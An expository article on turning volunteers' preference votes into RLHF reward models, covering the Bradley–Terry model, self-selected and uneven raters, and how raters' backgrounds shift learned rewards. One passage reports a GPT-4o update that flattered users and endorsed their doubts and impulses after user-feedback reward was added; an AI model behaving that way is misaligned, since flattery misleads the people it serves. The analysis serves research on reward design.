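# Turning volunteers' preference labels into a reward model: weighting, filtering and auditing

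## How volunteers' choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or a sensible length. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such picks to predict which answers people favour, and the developers then adjust the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and remains a standard stage in training chat models.

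A rater is anyone who gives such a judgment. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. But many raters are volunteers, unpaid people who chose to take part, such as visitors to public voting sites or users of a chat product who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon. Their choices cost the developer little and often concern questions that someone wanted answered. However, a developer usually wants the reward to represent a wider group, the target population, such as all adults in a country or all future users of a product. Because volunteers select themselves, they are seldom a fair sample of that population.

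### One comparison, from click to policy

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the French government's voting site of the same name. Visitors tick a box to consent to reuse of the data, type any question, and read two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them. They can continue the conversation, and the site reveals the models' names once they vote for one side. It requires no account and gives no payment, ranking or badge. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 250,000 votes.

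Suppose a volunteer asks how to keep a basil plant alive through the winter and picks answer A over answer B. Her vote is recorded as a preference label, which shows that a rater preferred one response to another for the same prompt, the text she typed. The label doesn't include her reasons. She may have picked A because it was correct and B was wrong, or only because A was friendlier or appeared on the left. The label also contains little about her, since the only identifier the site keeps is a short-lived session number.

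The developer next trains a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the standard construction that Lambert describes, the developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions and adds a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The model scores the prompt with each of the two answers, and training adjusts the parameters so that the chosen answer scores higher. Training usually makes a single pass through the labels to avoid overfitting. The trained model can score responses that no person has read, and the next step needs a great many of those scores.

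That step changes the policy, the language model that the developer trains to produce responses the reward model scores highly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA on one of its open models, describes a policy that writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts at each training step. Comparing every pair of responses to a prompt would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA's engineers arranged the responses in a ring and had the reward model compare each one with the next, which takes 16. A response's basic reward is its average score from the two comparisons it appears in. The training algorithm then makes the better-rewarded responses in each group more probable and the others less probable. If volunteers tended to prefer friendlier answers, the policy becomes friendlier in its answers about tax law as well as those about basil.

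Some developers skip the reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the labels, so any bias in them reaches the policy without passing through a reward model first.

### From vote shares to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

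$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. Inverting the formula converts a vote share $p$ into a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 60/40 split means odds of 1.5 to one, which gives a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41. A 75/25 split gives ln 3, about 1.10, and a 90/10 split gives ln 9, about 2.20. The gap grows faster as the vote nears unanimity. Moving from 90 to 99 per cent adds about 2.4, roughly six times as much as moving from 50 to 60.

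For a single label, the training loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

which is large when the rejected response has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen one is far ahead. Equal scores give a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whichever response won. Now let a hundred raters compare the same two answers, and let sixty choose A. Each label for A pushes the gap up with a strength equal to the probability that the model still gives to B, and each label for B pushes it down with a strength equal to the probability of A. The pushes balance when 60 × P(B) = 40 × P(A). That happens at P(A) = 0.6, the raters' own share, and hence at a gap of 0.41.

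On a voting site, a hundred raters will rarely see the same pair of responses, because visitors bring their own prompts. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features that recur across many pairs, such as length, tone or layout, and it links differences in score to those features. NVIDIA's reward model is a newer, generative kind that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring each from 1 to 5. The Nemotron engineers chose it because several recent studies found that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. It still learns from human comparisons, so any bias in them is also in its training data.

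In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) model each rater as attaching a private value to each response and judging it with some random error. If the error follows a Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula holds for that rater. But the reward model fits the average of all the raters' probabilities. A 60/40 split can come from a hundred raters who each slightly prefer A, or from sixty who firmly prefer A and forty who firmly prefer B, and the reward gap is 0.41 in both cases.

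Some pooled preferences fit no set of scores. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. To match these results, the winner's score in each pair would have to exceed the loser's by ln 2. But score gaps around a closed loop must add up to zero, and these add up to about 2.08. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, though the actual splits are two to one. A more powerful reward model does not solve this problem. Dong and colleagues show, under mild assumptions, that a richer representation of the responses separates answers that a crude one confuses, but also reveals more of these loops.

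### Noise and rater bias

Noise is error that varies at random from label to label and averages out. For example, A loses a vote when one visitor clicks the wrong button, and B loses one when another visitor does the same. Rater bias occurs when labels differ systematically from what the developer wants them to measure, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it.

Suppose the target population would split evenly between a long answer and a short one, but visitors to voting sites pick the long one 60 per cent of the time. With fifty votes from these visitors, the long answer's observed share will usually fall between 46 and 74 per cent, a range that includes the target population's 50 per cent. With ten thousand votes, it will usually fall between 59 and 61 per cent. The extra votes reduce the random error but not the bias, so the developer becomes confident in a reward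 gap of 0.41 when the gap should be zero.

Volunteers' labels are more biased than Lambert's rule of thumb suggests. The rule is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from an AI judge have low noise and high bias. But Lambert also lists human biases that do not average out, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with one's stated beliefs. Volunteers also select themselves, which Termignon and colleagues name among the influences on their site's model ranking. They advise readers to treat the positions as indicative.

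Bias can enter or grow at three stages before the policy is finished. In recruitment, the people who volunteer, especially those who vote often, may have different preferences from the target population. In aggregation, giving each response a single score averages many people's preferences, and the larger or more active group dominates the average. In optimisation, the policy moves towards responses that score highly, so a slight bias in the labels can appear in most of its answers.

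### What counts as volunteer preference data

A few projects have recruited volunteers to label preferences. In one, OpenAssistant, contributors wrote replies and ranked one another's (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Public voting sites now collect far more preferences. The largest, Arena, offers free use of many models and asks users to vote on anonymous pairs of replies. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

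The other large supply is unpaid feedback inside commercial products. A thumbs up or down rates a single response, so it isn't strictly a preference label, but a developer can still turn it into a reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on this feedback to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's early assessment, published in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behaviour in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because the update changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much the user feedback contributed.

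The word "volunteer" fits some of these people only loosely. Someone who taps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button has come to get work done and may give no thought to training. compar:IA has joined the curriculum of PIX, a French platform for digital skills, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site through PIX in 2026. Those students are unpaid, but a pupil whose teacher opens the page has not chosen to take part in quite the same way as a curious visitor.

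In paid annotation, the developer or a contractor picks the raters and gives them detailed written instructions. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to discard much of the early data and corrects the process along the way. Ideally, the raters compare responses from the model family being trained, because a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it has seen. Volunteers bring their own prompts, judge by their own needs, and compare whichever models the site hosts (104 on compar:IA in February 2026). Their labels therefore reflect ordinary use more closely, and the developer doesn't control the sample. Lambert lists as open questions how preferences from paid work compare with those of volunteers, and whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. Findings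 about paid raters may therefore not apply to volunteers.

### The place of human labels in current training

Developers now use two other sources of reward besides human preference labels. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer or run the code, so no rater is needed. For much of the rest, developers can ask another language model to choose, which is called AI feedback. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of an AI judgment at less than a cent. Using volunteers avoids most of the cost of human labels, though whoever runs the site still pays for the computing.

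NVIDIA's recipe combines task-based rewards with human preferences. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage uses automatically checked and similar task-based rewards across 21 training environments that range from mathematics to safety. A later, separate stage uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve the quality of interaction. The reward model built on human comparisons is also used throughout the primary stage. Its training data consist of HelpSteer3 (a preference dataset from NVIDIA's own team), a commercially usable part of a published set of Arena votes, and some newer human preference data. Arena's operators, when the site was called LMArena, told visitors that their preferences had already changed how models are trained, which is true of at least this family of models.

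Other developers collect no labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its rewards from a reward model that another group published. Its developers drew prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public collection of human comparisons, but did not use the human choices in training. Reusing a published reward model saves money and makes the work easy to reproduce, but a bias in one popular model can pass to many policies whose developers never saw the original labels.

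Visitors to compar:IA read that their votes feed a dataset to help refine future models, but the site's data terms allow responses from proprietary models, and from some open ones, to be used only for analysis and evaluation. A vote between two such responses can therefore affect a ranking but can't lawfully be used to train a reward model.

The leading companies do not disclose how they divide the work between human and AI judges. Lambert thinks machine-written text has largely replaced human writing as example answers. He considers the evidence on preferences mixed, because academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, while the leading laboratories still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. Human labels therefore no longer dominate the reward, but they are still used where no program can check the answer, which is also where raters' tastes differ most.

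### The comparison with citizen science

Citizen science, in which unpaid members of the public collect or classify data for research, has long had to produce reliable results from self-selected and uneven contributors. In a project such as Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. Several people look at each image, and researchers can mix in images whose classification they already know, estimate each person's accuracy and give the more accurate people more weight. These methods are also useful for volunteers' preference labels, but they rely on each question having a correct answer. A volunteer who disagrees with a well-founded consensus about a galaxy's shape has made a mistake, whereas raters may prefer different responses simply because they want different things. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and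 both may be wrong. Some prompts do have correct answers, and the methods carry over fairly well to those. But if a third of raters want a blunt reply and the rest want a gentle one, a method that treats disagreement as error will mark that third as unreliable and give them less weight.

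## Who volunteers, why they do it, and how unevenly

Members of the public who volunteer to compare AI answers are likely to be people already interested in AI, many of them young men. A small group of volunteers will probably cast a large share of the votes. The evidence for this unevenness is fairly good because websites log every vote, but the evidence on age and sex is much thinner because few projects collect that information.

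### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, the 2023 project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations, remains the best-documented case. It grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine-learning community. Kilcher and colleagues count over 13,500 volunteers who completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data. Kilcher and colleagues plot this distribution but don't give the power users' share as a percentage. They warn that the dataset probably over-represents these users' values and interests.

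Most volunteers heard of the project online, and surges in new contributors coincided with videos about it. Spanish became the dataset's second main language after English. Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community, and they thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting the site widely to Spanish speakers. One person's audience can therefore change who volunteers within weeks. This change is easy to see because every message has a language tag. If an English-speaking promoter had brought in an equally large audience with its own tastes, nothing in the data would have shown it.

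The project's best-known demographic figures are that 89.1 per cent of its annotators were male and that their median age was 26. Both come from an online form that 270 volunteers, about 2 per cent of the total, filled in. A random sample of that size would give the share of men to within about four percentage points. But the organisers announced the form on the project's Discord channel. As Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge, this favoured people who used Discord and were active at the time, and active contributors were also more likely to reply. The true share of men among all 13,500 volunteers could be well above or below 89 per cent. The figure may better describe the people who did most of the work, whose tastes weigh most in the labels. Nobody has published data linking the survey answers to the labels, which would settle this.

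For comparison, 44 per cent of American men and 44 per cent of American women said in February 2026 that they used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026). Some products had a larger share of male users, such as Claude, which 9 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women used. That is still only roughly two men to one woman, whereas the OpenAssistant survey found about eight to one. The countries and years differ, so the comparison is rough, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. ChatGPT use also varied by age in the same survey, with 61 per cent of adults under 30 using it, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

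OpenAssistant's respondents varied more widely in their reported education and familiarity with AI, and 41 per cent had never contributed to a community project before.

### Voters on comparison sites

A smaller Danish project found a similar skew. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) describes a survey in which volunteers compared 18 language models in Danish. Each volunteer picked at least three prompts from a list of 100, saw two unnamed models' answers to them, and then chose the better model. The survey had 477 responses when the paper was written. The researchers had promoted it mostly on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals, and answers to optional questions about age, sex and work suggested that young, male AI professionals were overrepresented.

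The volunteers' ranking of the models correlated at about 0.8 with the models' results on automatic tests of Danish. This suggests that the volunteers could tell strong models from weak ones. It is little evidence that they share other Danes' tastes, since a pensioner and a programmer may agree on which model writes correct Danish and still want different kinds of answer. Holm and colleagues treated all of one volunteer's responses as a block when they estimated the uncertainty, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The ranges for a model's win rate were typically about 25 percentage points wide, and they cover only chance error, not the additional error from self-selection.

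Less is known about voters on the larger sites. Termignon and colleagues say compar:IA's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and they think outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. But the site collects no information on age, education, occupation or region, so nobody can check this description, and developers can't correct the imbalance by weighting. Almost a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, which may reflect heavy use in schools and universities.

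*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes the same criticism of Arena, objecting that outsiders can't see the voters' demographics or education and arguing that this weakens trust in the rankings. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data also reflect two stages of self-selection, since people choose to use the site and then choose whether to vote. Someone who reads both answers, gets what she needed and closes the page leaves no label.

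The best recent evidence on Arena's voters comes from their behaviour. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024, which contains about 1.8 million votes under 491,867 identifiers. The average is fewer than four votes per identifier, but the identifiers come from network addresses, so a school might appear as one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop as two.

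### How a few people can outvote the rest

The average is again misleading. Chen and colleagues focused on the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions stayed fixed, and found that the most active 1 per cent of identifiers accounted for 22 per cent of them. The 6 per cent of identifiers that appeared over a month or longer accounted for 29 per cent.

Citizen science has the same pattern. In Space Warps, volunteers look at images of galaxies for signs of gravitational lensing, the bending of a distant galaxy's light by a nearer one. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, report that 769 volunteers made 150,000 classifications in two months, an average of 195 each. Across Space Warps projects, many volunteers classify just a few images while a few classify many thousands. Volunteering isn't the only cause of such unevenness, since about 50 professional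 researchers had graded the same collection of candidates, each grading between 4 and 8,032 images.

Votes look more evenly spread on 3D Arena, where visitors must log in before voting on pairs of computer-generated three-dimensional objects. Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, counts 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7 per cent of users cast more than 50 votes, and Ebert concludes that the site doesn't depend on a few "super voters". The published figures don't quite support that conclusion, because those users, about 300 people, must have cast at least 12 per cent of the votes and could have cast more than half. A project that wants to know how concentrated its labels are should report the share of votes cast by its busiest users, as Chen and colleagues do, rather than the share of users who are busy.

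A small calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose 1,000 volunteers produce 10,000 labels, each a choice between a long answer and a short one. Ten enthusiasts supply 22 per cent of the labels, as on Arena, and pick the long answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other 990 volunteers pick it 45 per cent of the time.

| Group | People | Votes | Votes for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
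| Enthusiasts | 10 | 2,200 | 1,980 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 7,800 | 3,510 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,490 |

The long answer wins with 54.9 per cent of the votes, although 99 per cent of the volunteers lean towards the short one. If each volunteer counted equally, the long answer would get 45.5 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is 0.18 in favour of the short answer when volunteers count equally and 0.20 in favour of the long one when votes do. In this example, the ten enthusiasts reverse the result once they cast more than about 11 per cent of the votes.

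The reversal depends on the enthusiasts having different tastes. If they chose like everyone else, their extra votes would cause no bias, though the developer would have fewer independent opinions than labels. On Arena, the difference between heavy and light voters looks modest on the one measure available. Voters can reject both answers as bad, and they did so in 17.1 per cent of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Without the most active 1 per cent of identifiers, the figure is 16.7 per cent, which implies a rate of about 18.5 per cent among the heavy voters. That comparison doesn't adjust for differences in which models the two groups saw, or measure whether heavy voters prefer longer or more technical answers, which would matter more for a reward model.

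Limiting each person's influence requires knowing which votes belong to the same person. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* counts only the first vote in each session on the newer version of the site, so that long sessions don't dominate its statistics, but someone who comes back every day is still counted every day. compar:IA's session numbers are short-lived, so ten visitors can't be distinguished from one person visiting on ten days. A project that wants to cap or reweight its heavy contributors has to choose a lasting identifier before it opens, and asking people to log in will put some of them off.

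### What volunteers want, and how it might alter their labels

Surveys suggest that many citizen scientists want to be useful. *Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of nearly 11,000 of that project's volunteers, whose leading motive was to contribute to scientific research. LMArena made a similar appeal, telling visitors that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress, but it also offered an immediate benefit, the chance to try leading models. Nobody knows how many of its voters are drawn by each. OpenAssistant's respondents gave a wide variety of reasons for taking part.

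A motive matters here only if it changes who labels what, or how they choose. Enthusiasm for AI clearly affects who takes part, and some evidence suggests that familiarity affects judgment. Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same month on the same pair of models, and found that voters who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. Part of this difference may exist because stricter people stay longer. But votes under the same identifier also became stricter over time, so at least some of the difference comes from voters changing. Enthusiasts may also favour a particular style, such as denser or more technical answers, but this is conjecture.

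Curiosity may lead people to test models instead of using them. Termignon and colleagues suspect that visitors to compar:IA submit shorter and simpler prompts than they would in daily life, though they haven't measured this. They also note that people avoid confidential or work-related questions because the site may publish any prompt. Casual testers don't have to use the answers they pick, which may affect how they vote. There is a hint of this in 3D Arena, where one model's output appears in two formats. Gaussian splats look bright and vivid but are hard to edit or animate, while meshes suit professional work. The splat version scored 78 rating points higher, equivalent to winning about 61 per cent of direct comparisons. Ebert contrasts this with users' frequent remarks that they value clean, usable meshes. The rating gap is solid evidence, but the remarks are anecdotal, and no one has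 checked whether people would vote differently if they had to work with the object afterwards.

OpenAssistant used points and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards to motivate contributors. They earned points for finishing tasks, and a reply earned more if other users later ranked it highly. The designers meant this to reward quality, but it also gave writers a reason to please the existing contributors. Points for finishing tasks gave rankers a reason to work fast. The reply form showed a progress bar to encourage longer messages, while the guidelines told rankers not to judge by length. These features could plausibly give the tastes of the most active members more influence over the labels, but nobody ran the project with and without points, so the effect is unknown. compar:IA has no points or badges, so this concern doesn't apply to it.

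Loyalty to a product should matter less where the site hides the models' names until after the vote. But *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of clear votes for one side on compar:IA came from a mode in which users select the two models themselves. A user who has picked her favourite and a rival might recognise the favourite's style and vote for it. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by comparing how often a model beats the same rival in the self-selected mode and in the random one. The same test isn't possible with thumbs-up buttons inside a product, since everyone who clicks knows whose product it is and has chosen to use it.

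OpenAssistant provides good evidence that volunteers choose the tasks they like. It let people pick a type of task or take a random one, and writing opening prompts proved so popular that the organisers had to introduce a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt still waiting in that lottery. Replying as the assistant took more effort and earned more points, though many users reported enjoying it most. People who like ranking, or who like ranking answers on certain subjects, may differ from those who skip it, which is a concern for preference labels. The task counts can't show whether they do.

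Dropping out is the hardest of these effects to study, because people who leave stop producing data. In the OpenAssistant survey, over 95 per cent of respondents were glad to have contributed, even though 41 per cent found the tasks repetitive. But contributors who had left out of boredom were the least likely to see the survey. On a voting site, people who dislike the usual style of chatbot answers may leave early, and the remaining votes would then make that style look more popular than it is. This is conjecture, but any site with lasting user identifiers can test part of it by comparing the first votes of people who came back with those of people who didn't.

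### Volunteers against paid workers

Much of the research on preference labels used paid raters, so it would help to know whether volunteers judge the same task differently. The closest experiments come from astronomy. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues took a task from Planet Hunters, where volunteers search records of stars' brightness for signs of planets. They gave it to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, under several payment schemes. Paid workers could perform about as well as the volunteers, and the payment scheme affected how they traded quality against speed.

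Holloway and colleagues compared how Space Warps volunteers and professional researchers sorted the same candidates into definite, probable, possible and non-lenses, taking the researchers' consensus as the correct answer. For non-lenses, one researcher's judgment carried as much information as 1.9 volunteers' judgments. The volunteers did less well on definite lenses, partly because they were reluctant to use the top grade, and both groups disagreed a good deal among themselves about the probable and possible lenses. The volunteers had received training images with feedback, and those who had seen more of these images gave more informative answers. Heavy contributors therefore helped this project, unlike in the example of long and short answers, where they caused the bias.

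Neither study covers matters of taste. Showing volunteers and paid workers the same pairs of answers would be a start, but differences in their labels could come from who they are or from why they take part. A project could separate these causes by offering payment to a random half of the volunteers who arrive at its site. Any difference between the halves would come from the payment, including its effect on who stays. Comparing the paid half with hired raters on the same rate would show how much depends on who was recruited.

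## How raters' backgrounds change what a model learns

A skewed group of volunteers biases a reward model only if they label differently from the people they stand in for. Raters' backgrounds seem to affect their labels, but most measured differences are modest, and people within any one group disagree a great deal. A reward model also gets some of its values from the language model it is built on, regardless of who the raters are. Nearly all the evidence on raters comes from paid participants.

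Raters' backgrounds can affect the labels through the prompts they write, how they judge the same answers, and how often they take part. Each effect needs a different remedy. If retired people ask about pensions more than the volunteers do, a developer can add pension questions. If they also prefer a different kind of answer to the same question, extra questions won't resolve the difference, and someone has to decide whose preference the reward model should follow. If they vote less often, the developer has to recruit more of them or give their labels more weight.

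### Who asks about what

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked people's ratings to unusually detailed information about the raters. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The sample included groups meant to match the British and American populations in age, ethnicity and gender. Everyone earned £9 an hour and first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant was asked to open two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

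Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people raise different subjects. They used software to group the opening prompts into 22 topics, which covered 70 per cent of the prompts, then estimated how each personal characteristic changed the chance of raising each topic, holding the type of conversation constant. About 11 per cent of these estimates were significant at the 1 per cent level, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But the groups overlapped heavily in what they discussed. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84 per cent were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

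A group's choice of topics can look like a difference in taste. The open model Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations on controversial subjects and lower in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A group that likes arguing about politics would therefore seem to favour Zephyr even if its members judged every answer as other people do. In a reward model, topic choice affects coverage. Each label compares answers to the same prompt, so a group that asks mostly about programming teaches the model what people like in programming answers, and the model has to extrapolate to other topics.

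PRISM's ranking also differed from the one Kirk and colleagues calculated by the same method from Arena's volunteer votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. PRISM's paid raters and Arena's volunteers judged some of the same models, but the difference in rankings is weak evidence about the effect of volunteering, because Arena's users asked more about programming and other tasks, the two samples contained different people, and PRISM instructed its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

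### How groups judge the answers

Model rankings in PRISM also varied by the raters' region. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants, Llama 2 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance. When the researchers repeatedly sampled 100 participants at random, the samples' collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so a small regional group could rank them differently without having unusual tastes.

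In a much larger sample, model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 paid American and British participants each talked to two unnamed models at once and chose between them. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over; in Britain it fell from second to tenth. If volunteers are as young as OpenAssistant's survey suggests, their votes would favor a model like Magistral.

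However, participants chose their own subjects, so the age gap reflects both what people asked about and how they judged the answers. Many lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so small differences can change their ranks a lot. The three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that samples should be representative, though they have released the data for others to check.

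Information about individual raters does little to predict their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM and tested how well statistical models predicted held-out choices. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, while a better model of participants as a whole added 1.11. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but half held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's taste well. More data may not help much. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later, and according to Chen and colleagues, training on one person's own preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's.

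Raters' backgrounds can change the reward a model learns even when they don't help predict individual choices. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of another prefer the long answer to the short one. The best guess for anyone in either group is "long", so knowing a person's group doesn't make the prediction more accurate. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group's labels give a reward gap of 0.20 between the two answers, and the second group's give 0.62, about three times as much.

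Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a subgroup of their American sample, selected the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Letting only men choose tended to give the population worse results than a representative draw of the same size. When only white people chose, the average for the whole population improved slightly, but non-white participants were worse off. The most popular model was the favourite in only 45 per cent of the conversations where it appeared, usually alongside three others.

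### Models trained on one group's ratings

These studies compare finished models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained new models on the ratings of particular groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and had each of them rate five responses, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. Every prompt concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad behaviour. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer in a particular way, such as as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality. Participants rated each response on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. Because everyone drew from the same pool and rated the same number of items, the design largely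 separates differences in judgment from the effects of topic choice and how often people gave ratings.

The percentage differences Ali and colleagues report are changes in odds, and they look smaller when converted to shares of people. The last column below shows what share of each group would agree with a description of a response if half of the comparison group agreed.

| Group | Compared with | Description of the response | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, against 50% |
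|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

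Only these seven of the 70 estimates are significant, and chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the 5 per cent level. The results for stereotyping, age and Black participants' ratings of sensitivity are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the others are less certain. The age result is odd because people over 60 rated helpfulness much as young adults did, though only 46 participants were over 60. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any quality.

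In the training experiment, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings. They did this with seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the outputs. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. In each comparison, training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

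Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by about 24 points, so the difference between women's and men's ratings is roughly a seventh of the total effect. For emotional awareness, training on everyone gained only about 8 points, and the gap between liberals and conservatives is more than half of that. (How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more for toxicity than whose ratings they used.)

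Conservatives and Black participants gave the responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. These participants may have given high marks to responses that GPT-4o-mini, the scoring model, would score lower. Their labels would then have done less to push the models towards responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. If so, the experiment shows that liberals' and White participants' ratings were closer to GPT-4o-mini's scoring, not that their ratings make a model more considerate. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85 per cent of the time, which supports the scores in general but can't rule out a five-point bias.

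A more serious problem is that the groups may have rated different responses. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings for a pool of 1,761 items. If the items were drawn at random, those ratings covered about a third of the pool, as did the matching sample of White participants' ratings, so about two-thirds of the items in one training set would be missing from the other. Two models trained on two random sets of ratings from the *same* group would also differ somewhat, and Ali and colleagues do not report how much. Repeating the experiment on seven models doesn't separate this variation from the effect of raters' backgrounds, since all seven learned from the same two sets.

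Agreement within groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A model trained on women's ratings therefore represents an average of ratings from women who often disagreed with one another.

The experiment makes it plausible that raters' backgrounds affect how a trained model responds on sensitive subjects. It doesn't measure how much volunteers would bias a reward model, because the participants were paid, they rated single responses instead of choosing between two, and the training method didn't use a reward model.

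### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from finished reward models and asking which groups' opinions they match. She or he tested seven open ones, three of them from OpenAssistant, mostly in 2024. One set of questions came from Pew surveys of Americans and covered 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. The reward model scores every possible answer to a question, and the formula below turns the scores into percentages, just as the Bradley–Terry formula does for two responses:

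$$P(\text{answer } c) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{r_k}}$$

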